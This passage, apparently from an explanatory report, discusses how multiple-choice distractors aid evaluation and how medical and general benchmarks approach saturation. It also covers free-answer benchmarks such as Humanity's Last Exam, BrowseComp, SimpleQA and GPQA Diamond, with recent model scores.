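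Distractors can also be useful. Guo and colleagues point out that turning multiple-choice training questions into open ones discards the contrast that experts built into the wrong options. In a test, a doctor's list of easily confused diagnoses can show whether a model can tell them apart, a distinction its free answer might never mention.

### Where multiple-choice benchmarks stand

High scores have made many multiple-choice tests less useful for comparing strong models. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) report that models reach near-human accuracy on medical multiple-choice benchmarks and that some of these tests are approaching saturation, the point where scores are too high to separate the best models. They reject the conclusion that these models are ready for clinical use, because a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of competence. GPT-6 Astra also had little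 room to improve on Bayram's Turkish exam questions in their original five-option form.

Several newer benchmarks require models to write some or all of their answers. Humanity's Last Exam combines multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, uses only short answers. Both use a language model to compare answers with a reference answer. OpenAI asked the question writers for SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, to write questions with one short, indisputable answer that would not change over time.

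Requiring free answers delays saturation but does not prevent it. In mid-2025, the best model scored 60% on GPQA Diamond without options, and models have improved a great deal since. In Chronologic's free-answer test of September 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2% on knowledge and inference, and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0% on filling gaps. Only the questions that required longer writing for a particular historical setting left much room for improvement, with a top score of 71.7%.
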